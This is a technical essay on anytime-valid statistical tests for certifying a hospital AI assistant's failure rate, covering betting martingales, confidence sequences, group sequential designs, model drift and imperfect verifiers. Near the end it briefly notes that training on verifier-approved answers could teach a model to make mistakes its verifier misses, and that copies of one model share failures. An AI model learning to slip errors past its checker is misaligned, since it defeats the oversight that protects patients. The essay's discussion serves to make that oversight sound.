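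Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that betting intervals outperformed the other methods they tried on simulated data from a skewed distribution, because the bets adapted to the data's small variance and asymmetry. They also extended the method to sampling without replacement, as when an evaluator draws cases from a finite question bank. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the older Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the same framework.

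### The stitched boundary

Betting intervals usually require a computer, but Howard and colleagues also provide a one-line formula. A single λ gives a straight-line limit on how far the number of failures can stray from its expected value. The line is tight around one sample size and loose elsewhere, and its interval never shrinks to zero width. Howard and colleagues therefore join many lines into a curve, which they call stitching.

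The version below divides the sample sizes into stretches that double in length. These are called "epochs", although nothing resets at the boundaries. Each epoch gets its own line and its own share of the error level δ. The shares must add up to no more than δ, so they have to shrink quickly enough for an infinite sum to stay finite. Epoch k, counting from k = 0, gets a share proportional to 1/(k + 1)^1.4. This gives about 32% of δ to the first epoch, 12% to the second and 7% to the third.

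For data with at most the spread of a standard normal distribution, the resulting limit on the sum of n deviations is

1.7 √(n [log log(2n) + 0.72 log(5.2/δ)]).

Pass-or-fail verdicts have a variance of at most 1/4, so the constant 1.7 can be halved. After K_n failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is

K_n/n + 0.85 √([log log(2n) + 0.72 log(5.2/δ)]/n),

and it holds for all n at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate moves, the target is the average of the conditional failure rates so far.

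This formula is a poor choice for the hospital. At α = δ = 5%, it would require about 1,570 cases without a failure, because it allows for a variance of 1/4, while a model that fails 5% of the time has a variance of only 0.0475. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple formula is vital. They generally prefer mixtures of bets, tuned to the sample size that matters most. A two-sided 95% mixture for normal data has a margin of about 3.0 standard errors at the sample size it was tuned for, and only about 3.6 at 100 times that size. They also give a version that replaces the worst-case variance with the squared prediction errors observed so far.

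### A shorter formula that fails the check

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a shorter margin,

r_n = √(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)).

The method repeatedly queries a language model with the same question until the answers establish whether the share of hallucinated answers is within a budget. Mohandas credits the margin to Howard and colleagues and states that it holds for all n simultaneously.

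The standard proof doesn't work for this margin because it requires the shares to add up to no more than δ. At n = 2^k, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error on one side to δ/(2(k + 1)), and the sum of these shares over k = 0, 1, 2, … is infinite.

A failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false, so it helps to compare the margin with the law of the iterated logarithm. If the true rate is one half, the standard error is 1/(2√n), and the margin in standard errors is

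φ(n) = √(2 log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)).

The ratio of φ(n) to √(2 log log n) tends to 1, which is a borderline case that the law doesn't cover. A sharper result, the Kolmogorov–Erdős–Feller test, does cover it. The test implies that, with probability 1, the observed rate crosses the margin infinitely often if the sum of φ(n) · exp(−φ(n)²/2)/n over all n is infinite. Here the exponential term equals δ/(2 log₂(2n)), so the terms of the sum shrink about as fast as √(log log n)/(n log n), and the sum is infinite. The formula therefore appears to be wrong as a statement about all n, at least when the true rate is one half.

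The sum grows so slowly that the flaw would hardly matter in any real deployment. But using the shorter margin despite the risk gains little. At n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the shorter two-sided margin is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the two-sided stitched formula.

The published results also don't match the formula. With the stated budget of 40% and δ = 5%, the formula can't certify a question before the 17th answer, even if every answer passes. Yet Mohandas reports that all the easy questions were certified after an average of 9.3 answers. The experiments must have used some other formula or setting, so they are not evidence for this one.

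### Why martingales keep turning up

Jean Ville proved his inequality in his 1939 doctoral thesis. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test multiplies likelihood ratios as the data arrive and rejects the hypothesis when the product is large enough. Ramdas and colleagues recount that Wald knew of Ville's thesis but proved the error bound from scratch. In 1967 Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences, which Robbins developed further with David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai. More recently, Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk, Peter Grünwald and others have recast much of this work in terms of betting.

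These methods all use nonnegative martingales or supermartingales. Khosravi and Huo call Ville's inequality "the unique source" of anytime validity. Ramdas and colleagues prove a narrower result about *admissible* methods, meaning those for which no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes better. Under their conditions, for any valid method that doesn't use martingales, there is one that does and performs at least as well.

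For example, the 59-case test can be proved valid by multiplying 0.95 by itself 59 times, without using Ville's inequality. But if the failure rate is exactly 5%, the model's chance of passing the test is 0.95^59 at the outset and 0.95^(59 − t) after t passes. The second chance divided by the first is 0.95^−t, which is exactly the wealth of a hospital that stakes everything. Ramdas and colleagues use the same construction in their proof for sequential tests.

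Which e-processes are admissible depends on the hypothesis. If it specifies a single distribution for the data, the admissible e-processes are exactly the nonnegative martingales with an expected starting value of 1. For p-values, the counterpart is a "max-martingale", which replaces the expected value with the smallest upper bound that holds with probability 1.

If the hypothesis covers many distributions, an admissible e-process is the lowest of a collection of martingales, one for each distribution, and it need not be a martingale under all of them. This part of the theorem requires a reference distribution under which any event that can occur by a given time under some member of the family can also occur. A record containing only verdicts meets this requirement, since every finite sequence of passes and failures can occur at a 5% failure rate. Ramdas and colleagues extend the result to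 confidence sequences by treating each one as a collection of tests, one for each candidate value.

The hospital's hypothesis includes every rate of 5% or more. The hospital's wealth is a martingale if the rate is always exactly 5%, but only a supermartingale if the rate is higher. Ramdas and colleagues show that such a process can still be admissible, using a similar hypothesis that a normal mean is zero or less. Their argument also applies to the hospital's wealth when the record contains only verdicts.

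For a test at a fixed error level δ to be admissible, the martingale must also equal exactly 1/δ when the test rejects and fall to zero otherwise. After 59 clean passes, the wealth is about 20.6 rather than 20, so the true chance of a false certificate is 4.85% rather than the allowed 5%, and the rule is, strictly speaking, inadmissible. To use the remaining 0.15 percentage points, the hospital would have to issue a few certificates at random, which regulators are unlikely to welcome.

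The theorem does not specify which martingale to use. Staking everything and staking half both give admissible e-processes, but the one that stakes everything is useless after a single failure. Using a supermartingale does not guarantee efficiency either. Ramdas and colleagues apply their theory to tests of whether a distribution is symmetric and find that an established supermartingale method can be improved.

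## What anytime validity costs in test cases

An anytime-valid rule covers every moment, including those when the hospital never looks, so it needs more test cases than a rule that covers only the moments when the hospital does look. Suppose a frozen version of the assistant releases every answer and fails independently on 2% of questions, and the failure budget and the error level are both 5%. A certificate would be true because the failure rate is below the budget, so we can compare the two kinds of test by how soon each can issue one.

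### A 2% model and a 5% budget

For a fixed-horizon test, the hospital could run 234 cases and allow up to 6 failures. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time passes this test 4.99% of the time, and the 2% model passes about 81% of the time. To raise the 2% model's chance of passing to 95%, the hospital needs 386 cases and can allow up to 12 failures.

The sequential alternative is to bet against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and certify when the wealth reaches 20. For a model that fails 2% of cases, the best stake is 60% of the wealth. Each pass then multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. A model with no failures is certified after 97 cases, and each failure adds about 30 more. On average the hospital needs between 247 and 249 cases. Half of all streams finish within 188 cases, but about one in twenty takes more than 550.

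The average is well below 386, but at any given sample size the bet is less likely to have certified the 2% model than a fixed test designed for that size. By case 234 the bet has certified the model in about 62% of streams, compared with 81% for the fixed test. By case 386 the figures are about 85% and 95%. If the fixed test ends with 7 failures, the hospital has no certificate and no error level left for another attempt. The bet can continue, and it eventually certifies the 2% model with probability 1.

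The bet does worst when the hospital reads it only once. At case 234 it can pass with at most 4 failures, so a single look there succeeds about half the time. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives a similar example. A fixed test needs 2,676 observations for a 95% chance of detecting an effect, while an anytime-valid test read only at that size has a 73% chance. In *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), anytime-valid tests needed a larger worst-case sample than fixed tests of equal power, but their average sample was no larger and sometimes smaller.

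### Where the 247 comes from

With the best stake, the logarithm of the wealth rises by ln(0.98/0.95) after a pass and falls by ln(0.05/0.02) after a failure. Its average change per case is

0.98 · ln(0.98/0.95) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.05) ≈ 0.0305 − 0.0183 ≈ 0.0121.

This quantity is the *relative entropy* (or KL divergence) between a 2% and a 5% failure rate. It measures how much evidence an average case provides against the higher rate when the lower one is true. The log wealth has to climb from 0 to ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the average number of cases is about

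ln(1/δ) / KL(2%, 5%) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0121 ≈ 247.

The true average is slightly higher because the wealth usually overshoots 20. The last step is always a pass, which adds only 0.031 to the log wealth, so the average can't exceed 249.3.

Any other valid test that is certain to certify the 2% model eventually needs at least 247 test cases on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove this lower bound in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* for independent draws from one distribution, with almost no restriction on the hypotheses. Special cases go back to Wald.

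The number of cases an anytime-valid test needs rises steeply as the model's failure rate approaches its budget. For a model that fails 3% of the time, the relative entropy is about 0.0049, so the test needs at least 613 cases on average. The fixed test also does worse near the budget, and with 234 cases it certifies the 3% model only 44% of the time.

These averages also assume that the hospital knows the failure rate when it chooses the stake. If it stakes 60% of its wealth and the model in fact fails 3% of the time, it needs about 1,120 cases instead of 613. Above a failure rate of about 3.3%, it may never get its certificate.

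### What "rate-optimal" leaves out

Khosravi and Huo call their method's certification time "rate-optimal". They write η for the safety margin, which here is the gap of 3 percentage points between budget and failure rate. For a fixed bet of λ = η/2, they prove that the average time to a certificate is at most

4(ln(1/δ) + 1)/η².

They also prove that any sequential test needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/η² cases. "Rate-optimal" means only that both expressions grow at the same rate as the margin η shrinks or the error level δ falls.

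In the hospital's example, the upper bound is about 17,800 cases, 72 times the best possible average of 247. The lower bound, before simplification, is about 218 cases. It is below 247 because it allows the test to miss a safe model 5% of the time.

Most of the gap comes from one step in the proof of the upper bound. The average growth of log wealth is roughly λη minus a penalty proportional to λ² times the average squared result, where a failure counts as 0.95 and a pass as −0.05. Khosravi and Huo replace the average squared result with 1, its largest possible value. For a model that fails 2% of cases, the average is about 0.02, because nearly every answer passes. With the true value, the same fixed bet takes about 6,700 cases.

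Khosravi and Huo's method uses a cautious running-average bet, which divides the estimated margin by (1 − α)², or about 0.90. For the 2% model, λ settles near 0.03/0.90, or 0.033, and the hospital needs about 3,000 cases. They state that this bet achieves the same rate as the fixed bet, but their proof covers only the fixed bet.

The constant also depends on the budget α. For small margins, the relative entropy is about η²/(2α(1 − α)), so the lowest achievable average number of test cases is about 2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/η². The factor 2α(1 − α) is 0.095 at a budget of 5% and about 0.02 at 1%, compared with 4 in the upper bound. The bound is therefore loosest for the strict budgets that a hospital is likely to want.

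These figures are all for a single release threshold. Khosravi and Huo test 15 thresholds and require wealth of about 493, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed with any of the bets.

### Choosing the bet

Khosravi and Huo conclude that an operator can speed up certification only by widening the margin through a better confidence score, and that the method's settings don't help. The example contradicts this. The best stake from the previous section, written in terms of λ, is

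λ = (α − p)/(α(1 − α)),

or about 0.63 for the 2% model. This is 19 times the bet that their rule settles on. If they divided the estimated margin by α(1 − α) instead of (1 − α)² and kept their cap at half the wealth, the average would fall from about 3,000 cases to about 260. The bet would still be predictable, so the error level would not change.

Chen and Weng give a more general formula, the margin divided by the sum of the variance and the squared margin. It comes from a quadratic approximation to log wealth, which does not hold here because one failure can wipe out most of the wealth. For the 2% model the formula gives λ ≈ 1.46, above the limit of about 1.05 at which the hospital stakes all its wealth.

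They also describe a rule by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that bets half of this amount, using running estimates of the mean and variance. Once the estimates have settled, λ is about 0.73 and the hospital needs about 260 cases. That is very close to the optimum, even though the rule doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance. The estimates are noisy early on, so the average number of cases needed over whole streams would probably be somewhat higher.

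### The price of a running estimate

A hospital that wants a confidence sequence needs more test cases than one that wants a single yes-or-no answer. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, give two reasons why these sequences are wide. They stay valid no matter how long testing continues, and most of them are exact for finite samples, whereas the usual textbook interval relies on a normal approximation.

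For a guarantee that holds for unlimited time, the law of the iterated logarithm requires a margin that grows like √(2 log log n) standard errors. This growth is slow, reaching only 2.29 at a million cases. Covering every look widens the margin more than this growth does. The two-sided mixture for normal data from the previous section has a margin of about 3.0 standard errors at the size it was tuned for, compared with 1.96 for an interval read once. Since width shrinks as 1/√n, the hospital needs (3.0/1.96)², or about 2.3, times as many cases for the same width. At 100 times the tuned size, it needs about 3.4 times as many.

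A log log term also appears in tests that have to certify every model below the budget, however small the margin. Agrawal and colleagues show that any such test needs an average of at least order log log(1/KL)/KL cases for some models arbitrarily close to the budget. The bet tuned to a 2% model avoids this term only because it does not reliably certify models that fail 4% of the time.

Using each case more efficiently can save more cases than anytime validity adds. *CELEUS* selects the most informative questions from a fixed pool and uses predicted scores for the rest. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated cases than the methods it was compared with, while keeping an anytime-valid guarantee.

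### Group sequential tests and error spending

Many evaluators need more than one look at the data, but not unlimited looks. Suppose the hospital wants one interim check. It could certify after 117 cases if it has seen at most 1 failure, and otherwise continue to 242 cases and certify if it has seen at most 6 failures in total. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 1.8% chance of being certified at the first check and a 3.2% chance at the second, for a total of just under 5%.

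This design is called a group sequential test. It certifies the 2% model about 80% of the time, almost as often as the fixed test of 234 cases. It uses at most 242 cases, only 8 more than the fixed test, and about 202 on average. In the hospital's example, the lower average is well worth the slightly higher maximum.

With more checks, the evaluator has to decide how to distribute the error level among them. An *error-spending function* specifies how much of δ the test may have used by the time it has seen a fraction t of the planned cases. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) compares three common choices:

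- linear: δt
- Pocock: δ ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming: 1 − Φ(z/√t), where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ.

At δ = 5%, the three spending functions allow 2.5%, 3.1% and 1.0% respectively to be spent by the halfway point. Pocock's function makes early certificates easier, and O'Brien–Fleming's saves most of the error level for the end. Staff can move or add a check, because the function determines how much of the error level they may have spent by any t, but the results so far must not influence when they check.

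Group sequential tests do better than betting tests when the schedule is known. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments with 20 equally spaced looks and an error level of 2.5%. A group sequential test detected the effect 86.1% of the time and a betting test 72.3%, and both stopped after about 140 patients per arm on average. The ranking reversed under continuous monitoring. They recommend group sequential tests for fixed schedules and betting tests where unplanned looks are likely.

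Mathis and Waudby-Smith fill the remaining gap with *confidence horizons*, which stay valid at every sample size between a starting point m and a multiple of it, Δm. If Δ is 1, this is the ordinary interval for one sample size. Over a bounded window, the margin can be a constant number of standard errors, because the law of the iterated logarithm rules that out only when the looks go on forever. The constant-margin version is a continuous form of Pocock's design. Another version, corresponding to O'Brien and Fleming's design, is wider for most of the window and narrower at the end. Both rely on a large-sample approximation, which I would not trust for a hospital with only five or six failures in its record.

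### Is anytime validity free?

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that a test with a known maximum sample size N can also be valid after every earlier case without losing power at N. Their construction works for any fixed-horizon test. After each case, the hospital calculates the probability that the test will end in a certificate, given the results so far and assuming the model fails exactly 5% of the time from then on.

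In the 234-case test, this probability starts at 4.99%. If the hospital has seen 2 failures after 117 cases, the test passes only if there are at most 4 more in the remaining 117, and the probability is about 30%. It ends at 1 if the fixed test passes and 0 if it doesn't. As with the 59-case test in the previous section, dividing this probability by its starting value gives the wealth of a bet, which is about 6 after the first 117 cases and ends at either 20 or zero.

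Koning and van Meer prove that the hospital may abandon the plan at any point and use the intermediate value as the error level of a new test on new cases. With a value of 30%, the hospital could certify the model if the next 24 cases all pass, since 0.95^24 is about 29%. The 2% model has a 62% chance of being certified this way, compared with 91% if the hospital completes the original plan. The overall error level remains below 5% either way. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that methods for changing clinical trials midway, some of which use the same conditional probability, are formally equivalent to anytime-valid tests built from bets.

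A test can be anytime-valid without the large loss of power often attributed to anytime validity. In Koning and van Meer's example with 100 normal observations, the standard fixed test has 91% power. A sequential test that uses the true effect has 79%, and one that estimates the effect from the data has 47%. Their own sequential test keeps the full 91% at the hundredth observation.

It doesn't provide an early certificate. The hospital may not certify until the value reaches 1, so a value of 30% is only progress towards a certificate. In the 234-case test, the value reaches 1 at the 228th pass, when the total could not reach 7 failures even if every remaining case failed. This saves at most six cases. The guarantee also ends at N. If the test finishes with 7 failures, the value is zero, which leaves no error level for continuing, while a bettor who never staked everything still has some wealth.

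To stop much earlier, the hospital has to accept a trade-off. Stochastic curtailment, an old method, certifies once the probability of passing the final test exceeds a cut-off γ, which raises the error level from δ to at most δ/γ. With γ = 90%, a 5% error level rises to at most 5.6%. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, instead lower the final test's error level slightly and set the cut-off by simulation.

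In their examples, a maximum sample about 2% larger restores the power of the fixed test, and the average saving in sample size is around 20–25% when there is a real effect. For one effect size, the fixed test had 90% power, their test 91% and a betting test 44%. The 44% may reflect the particular bet as much as betting in general, since power fell sharply in Koning and van Meer's example when the bet had to learn the effect. Like Koning and van Meer's construction, the method needs a maximum sample size chosen in advance, so it suits a long evaluation better than a contract with no end date.

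### Which guarantee fits which plan

The figures for the 2% model assume a 5% budget and a 5% error level.

| Plan of testing | Suitable guarantee | Cost in cases |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen model, one batch, one decision | Fixed-horizon binomial test | 234 for an 81% chance of a certificate; 386 for 95% |
| One or more scheduled checks | Group sequential test | With one interim check, 202 on average and 242 at most, for an 80% chance |
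| Frequent checks up to a known maximum | Stopping on the predicted final result | A maximum about 2% above the fixed test's in Holmes and Walker's examples |
| Checks at any time, with no set end | Anytime-valid bet | 247 to 249 on average with the best stake, with no maximum |
| A running estimate, read at any time | Confidence sequence | At least 2.3 times as many as a single interval of the same width, for normal data |

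## What has been certified when the failure rate changes

If a model is frozen, a certificate that is true when issued stays true. But the hospital updates its assistant every Monday. Its betting test remains valid through the updates, but the hospital still has to know which rounds a certificate refers to.

When the wealth reaches 20, the hospital may conclude only that the failure rate was below 5% in at least one round so far, and that round may be long past. Trakas and colleagues are explicit about this for their robot controllers. Their tests choose among possible safety margins, and p_s(c) is the probability that the loss caused by an imperfect model exceeds the margin c in round s. They prove that

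P(every certified margin c had p_s(c) < α in some round s before its certification) ≥ 1 − δ.

They add that "this guarantee concerns past observations". It doesn't show which round was safe or ensure that the failure rate was below α when the certificate was issued.

For a single margin, the proof splits the rounds at the first safe one. If betting stops just before that round, no bet placed is favourable, so by Ville's inequality the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. From the first safe round onwards, any certificate counts as true, however the failure rate changes later.

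This can be a very weak claim. Suppose half of the hospital's questions come at night, when they are simple and the assistant never fails, while by day it fails on 20% of them, so its overall failure rate is 10%. If the hospital stakes half its wealth on each night-time question and nothing by day, it gets a certificate after 116 night-time questions. The stakes are predictable, since everyone knows the time of day before the verdict, and the certificate is true, but the day staff learn nothing from it about the failure rate on their questions.

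### What a constant stake adds

With the same stake in every round, the hospital can claim more. Divide each round's multiplier by its expected value, 1 + λ(α − p_t). The product of these ratios is a martingale whatever the rates are, so with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/δ forever. On such a stream,

W_n < (1/δ) · ∏ (1 + λ(α − p_t)), with the product over t = 1, …, n.

If the wealth W_n is at least 1/δ, the product must exceed 1. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the sum of the differences α − p_t must then be positive, so the average of p_1, …, p_n is below α.

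If the stake varies, the same argument covers only a weighted average, with each round weighted in proportion to its λ_t. In the night-time example, the daytime rounds have zero weight. Khosravi and Huo adjust the stake based on the record so far, so this argument shows only that their certificates cover the weighted average.

### A model that goes from 1% to 20%

Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of questions for 1,000 rounds, and an update then raises the rate to 20%. If the hospital stakes half its wealth each time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

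0.99 · ln 1.0263 + 0.01 · ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0188

per round. It reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.00 near round 160, and the hospital gets a true certificate.

By the time of the update, the log wealth has reached about 18.8, which corresponds to a wealth of about 140 million. It then falls by about 0.118 per round on average, so it takes around 134 rounds to drop back below ln 20. The assistant produces about 27 failures in that time.

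The running failure rate reacts even more slowly. After m rounds at the new rate, its expected value is

(10 + 0.2m) / (1,000 + m),

which doesn't pass 5% until m = 267. By then about 53 of the last 267 answers have failed, and a dashboard that shows the rate since launch has typically reported a model within budget for nearly the whole time. A longer good record makes the delay worse. If the assistant had run at 1% for 10,000 rounds, the running rate would take about 2,670 rounds to pass 5%.

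A bad start delays the certificate. If the assistant fails 20% of the time for the first 100 rounds and 1% afterwards, the hospital needs about 790 more rounds to get its certificate, because it must first make up its losses from the first 100.

Trakas and colleagues show a certificate going out of date on simulated stock prices. A margin is a daily percentage loss, and it is safe on a given day if the chance of a larger loss is below 5%. Their test certified a margin of 9.6% on day 98, the earliest day possible with their stakes. It did not certify a margin of 2.3% until day 725, after 21 days with larger losses. The chance of a loss above 2.3% was below 5% that day, but it later rose above 5% again, and the test could not revoke the certificate.

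### A certificate that outlasted 340 failures

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) certify that a group of cooperating AI agents succeeds on more than a given share of its missions. To check their software, they fed it a constructed sequence of outcomes. The software issued a certificate at mission 14. The sequence later included 340 failures in a row, and the certificate stayed in force through all of them.

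The reported wealth figures are consistent with a run of 60 successes before the failures and a required success rate of 80%. If so, the system succeeded in 60 of 400 missions, or 15%, and ended with a valid certificate that its success rate was above 80%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that this behaviour is correct. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches the threshold, and later failures can't undo a crossing. In their words, certification is "a statement about the path, not the present". They also simulated 8,000 streams for each of six stakes, with the success rate exactly at the limit. At most 4.71% of the streams for any stake ever crossed the 5% test's threshold.

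They consider it a mistake to recompute a certificate from the current wealth. That seems too strict for a constant stake. If the wealth is at least 20 now, the hospital may claim that the average failure rate up to now is below 5%, and it should stop making that claim when the wealth drops below 20. The certificate from round 160 remains true, but it describes only the first 160 rounds. A display could reasonably show both if it gives the rounds each one covers.

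Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that upgrading a model invalidates its certificate, and that they don't know how quickly a certificate decays as conditions drift. This is consistent with a test that tolerates changes between rounds, because the test's certificate covers only the missions already run. After an upgrade, the old certificate still holds for those missions, but it supports no conclusion about the new model unless something limits how much worse the new model can be.

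### Four failure rates

A claim that the assistant's failure rate is below 5% can refer to at least four quantities. In the 1%-to-20% example, these quantities already differ widely at round 1,200, which is 200 rounds after the update.

| Failure rate | Value at round 1,200 | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate | 20% | A test combined with a limit on how far the rate can have risen |
| Running average of the conditional rates | 4.2% | Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences; a bet with a constant stake |
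| Realised proportion of failures | Usually between 3.1% and 5.3% | A simple count for past rounds; Khosravi and Huo's bound for future ones, if certified thresholds stay safe |
| Rate on a fixed population | 1% for the old version and 20% for the new, if the questions resemble the traffic | A fixed-horizon test, or a sequential test without replacement, on one frozen version |

The current failure rate matters most to the next patient, but no test can certify it from past verdicts alone. If two hospitals run identical assistants for 1,000 rounds and one then installs a bad update, their records up to round 1,000 have the same distribution. Any rule that uses only those records will therefore certify the next answer equally often at both hospitals.

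Trakas and colleagues fill this gap with outside knowledge. They assume a known bound on how much the risk can have risen since the test, based on how far the robot has moved, how its commands have changed and how much the disturbances can vary. In a simulated maze, they wanted a risk of at most 30% at every step, so they tested margins against a risk limit of 25% and used a certified margin only while the bound on the increase was at most 5 percentage points.

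In their runs, the risk of the next step never exceeded 30%. Two competing methods that aim for a 30% average over time exceeded that level at some step in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. The margin the controller needed for the guarantee depended on the quality of the bound. With a crude bound, the margin averaged 97% of the safe fallback, so the certificates hardly helped. The most refined bound brought the average down to 52% by accounting for the shapes of nearby obstacles and the robot's changing distance from them, and by limiting the effect of changing disturbances more tightly.

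A robot's speed and the layout of a maze limit how quickly the robot's risk can change. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much fine-tuning can change a language model's risk, so the hospital would have to assume a limit or estimate one from earlier updates.

Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences cover the running average of p_1, …, p_n at every n, even when the failure rate changes. The betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, as described earlier, assume a constant rate. The argument for constant stakes applies to one budget fixed in advance, which is enough for a certificate but doesn't give an interval for a changing average.

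These averages are of conditional rates, which can differ from the rate across many deployments. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which one fair coin toss decides whether a system succeeds on every mission or fails on every mission. Before the toss, each mission has a 50% chance of success. A test for a success rate above 50%, run at a nominal error level of 5% with half the wealth staked each time, issues a certificate after eight successes, so half of all such systems get one. These certificates are false if they are read as claims that the rate across systems is above 50%, but after the first mission, the conditional success rate of a system that succeeded is 100%. The hospital's contract concerns its own assistant, so the conditional rate is the appropriate one.

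The contract caps the realised proportion, which is the share of released answers that the check has flagged. The hospital can read this share from its log without statistics, and needs a theorem only to promise something about the future log. Even with a good model, the hospital can't guarantee that the share will never exceed 5%, because any failure among the first 19 answers would put it above 5%. If the assistant fails 3% of the time, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.97^19, or about 44%.

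Khosravi and Huo therefore prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the realised share of failures among released answers never exceeds α plus an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers. One δ covers the chance of certifying a threshold before it is safe, and the other covers the chance of too many failures among answers released at safe thresholds. The bound also requires conditions that keep a certified threshold safe.

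The theorem does not specify the constants in its margin. The stitched formula from earlier has the same form and gives a margin of 6.2 percentage points at 1,000 answers with δ = 5%. With that margin, a log with 11% flagged answers would satisfy the theorem but breach the contract. A margin that accounted for the low variance of rare failures would be narrower, but the contract would still need to state a tolerance for the early weeks.

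**The rate on a fixed population.** The hospital might instead keep a bank of 1,000 questions and ask what share of them a given version fails. This is the usual benchmark score. Running the whole bank gives that share exactly, apart from any randomness in the model's replies. If the evaluator draws questions without replacement and wants to stop early, she can't use 5% as the reference rate for every bet. Suppose exactly 50 of the 1,000 answers would fail. If 30 failures turn up in the first 500 questions, only 20 remain among the other 500, so the conditional failure rate is 4% although the rate for the bank is still 5%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's version for sampling without replacement adjusts the reference rate after each draw.

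The questions in a test bank are fixed, but the mix of questions patients ask can change. Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of routine questions and 12% of questions about drug interactions. If questions about drug interactions rise from a tenth of the traffic to half, the current failure rate rises from 3% to 7%, even though the model and its score on the bank haven't changed.

### All answers and released answers

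Each of these rates can be computed over all questions or over only the released answers. As with conformal risk control, the rate over all questions can be within the budget while the rate over released answers exceeds it.

Khosravi and Huo compared the overall failure rate with the failure rate among released answers, using A-RCPS, an earlier anytime-valid method that limits the overall rate. On synthetic data with a 10% budget, the overall rate was 4.2%, but 14.7% of the released answers failed. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the two rates were 12.8% and 20.6%.

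Their description of the overall rate is a little unclear. They write that every round's verdict contributes to it, which would include failures among withheld answers. Released answers would then fail three and a half times as often as all answers, and choosing which to release by confidence score would be worse than choosing at random. The figures make more sense if a withheld answer counts as a non-failure. Then A-RCPS released about 29% of its answers in the synthetic test, since 0.29 × 14.7% is about 4.2%, and about 62% on MedQA.

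A-RCPS did nothing wrong by its own standard. If a withheld answer costs nothing and the hospital wants to limit harm per question asked, the overall rate is a sensible target. The hospital's contract counts released answers, so it needs a test whose bets depend on release. For a threshold that releases an answer with probability a_t, with a failure rate of r_t among released answers, the expected result of a round in Khosravi and Huo's test is

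a_t (r_t − α).

This is negative exactly when the selective rate is below the budget. An anytime-valid guarantee on the overall rate can't replace it, because the hospital would also need to know the share of answers released, and that share changes with the threshold.

An update can also raise the selective rate without changing the model's overall quality. Suppose the assistant fails on 8% of all questions. It releases the 80% of answers it is most confident about, of which 3% fail, and withholds the rest, of which 28% fail. If an update leaves the answers as good as before but makes the confidence score uninformative, 8% of the released answers will fail, although a weekly accuracy test on all questions would show no change.

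To compare thresholds, the hospital also needs verdicts on answers it didn't release, which is why Khosravi and Huo run the verifier in every round. If the hospital checked only released answers, its guarantee would still hold, but the hospital could never gather evidence for a more permissive threshold than the one in use.

### Verdicts and real failures

All of these rates count verdicts. Suppose the verifier catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers. If the real failure rate is p, the rate that the test sees is

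s·p + f(1 − p).

If a judge misses half of all failures and never flags a good answer, an assistant with a true failure rate of 8% appears to fail 4% of the time. Against a 5% budget, a test using the best bet would certify this assistant after about 2,660 answers on average. The certificate would be correct about the rate of failures the judge reports, and further testing would only strengthen the evidence for it.

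If the hospital is sure the judge catches at least half of all failures, it can set the test's budget at 2.5% to certify a real rate below 5%. For an assistant that really fails 2% of the time, this raises the average number of cases from 247 to about 500. But the hospital has to establish the catch rate on failures it has found by other means, and that rate can change too. In the live experiments, Khosravi and Huo's models trained on answers the verifier had passed. Such training could teach a model to make mistakes that the verifier overlooks. If the catch rate fell from 100% to 50% while the real failure rate stayed at 8%, the logged failure rate would fall from 8% to 4%.

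Khosravi and Huo tested a noisy verifier by flipping up to 20% of the verdicts at random. The selective failure rate stayed below their 30% budget, while the assistant released fewer answers. This is reassuring only about errors that make the model look worse than it is. When most answers are good, random flips create more false alarms than missed failures, so flipping 10% of verdicts makes an 8% failure rate look like 16.4%. A lenient judge makes the model look better than it is, and Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect judges as an open problem.

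Their variant for expensive verifiers may help. It checks a random fraction of answers and weights each verdict more heavily to compensate, which preserves the error level. In a test on maths problems, checking a tenth of the answers delayed the first certificate from about round 70 to about round 705, so the number of checks stayed roughly the same. A hospital with a lenient automatic judge could have doctors review a random tenth of the answers and base its certificate on their verdicts alone.

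Using a second copy of the assistant as the judge is riskier. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 6,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another running the same model. When either agent failed, both failed in 90% of cases. The figure was 79% when the second agent came from a different vendor, so much of the overlap probably came from passing on bad work rather than from shared blind spots. The experiment didn't involve judges, but it gives little reason to expect a model to catch its own mistakes.

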